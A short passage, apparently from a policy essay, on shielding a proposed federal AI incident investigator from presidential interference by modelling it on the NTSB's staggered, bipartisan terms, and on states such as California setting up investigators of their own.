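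I would expect both a company's defenders and its critics to worry about political interference. A president might use an investigator to punish a developer that had offended him, or cut the investigator's staff to protect a developer he favoured. Members of the NTSB serve staggered terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to the same party. These protections are imperfect, since Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before Brown's term had ended. They are still better than setting up a board by executive order, which gave the Cyber Safety Review Board no protection.

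States could serve as a backup if a president neglected the federal investigator. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could therefore create an investigator of its own.
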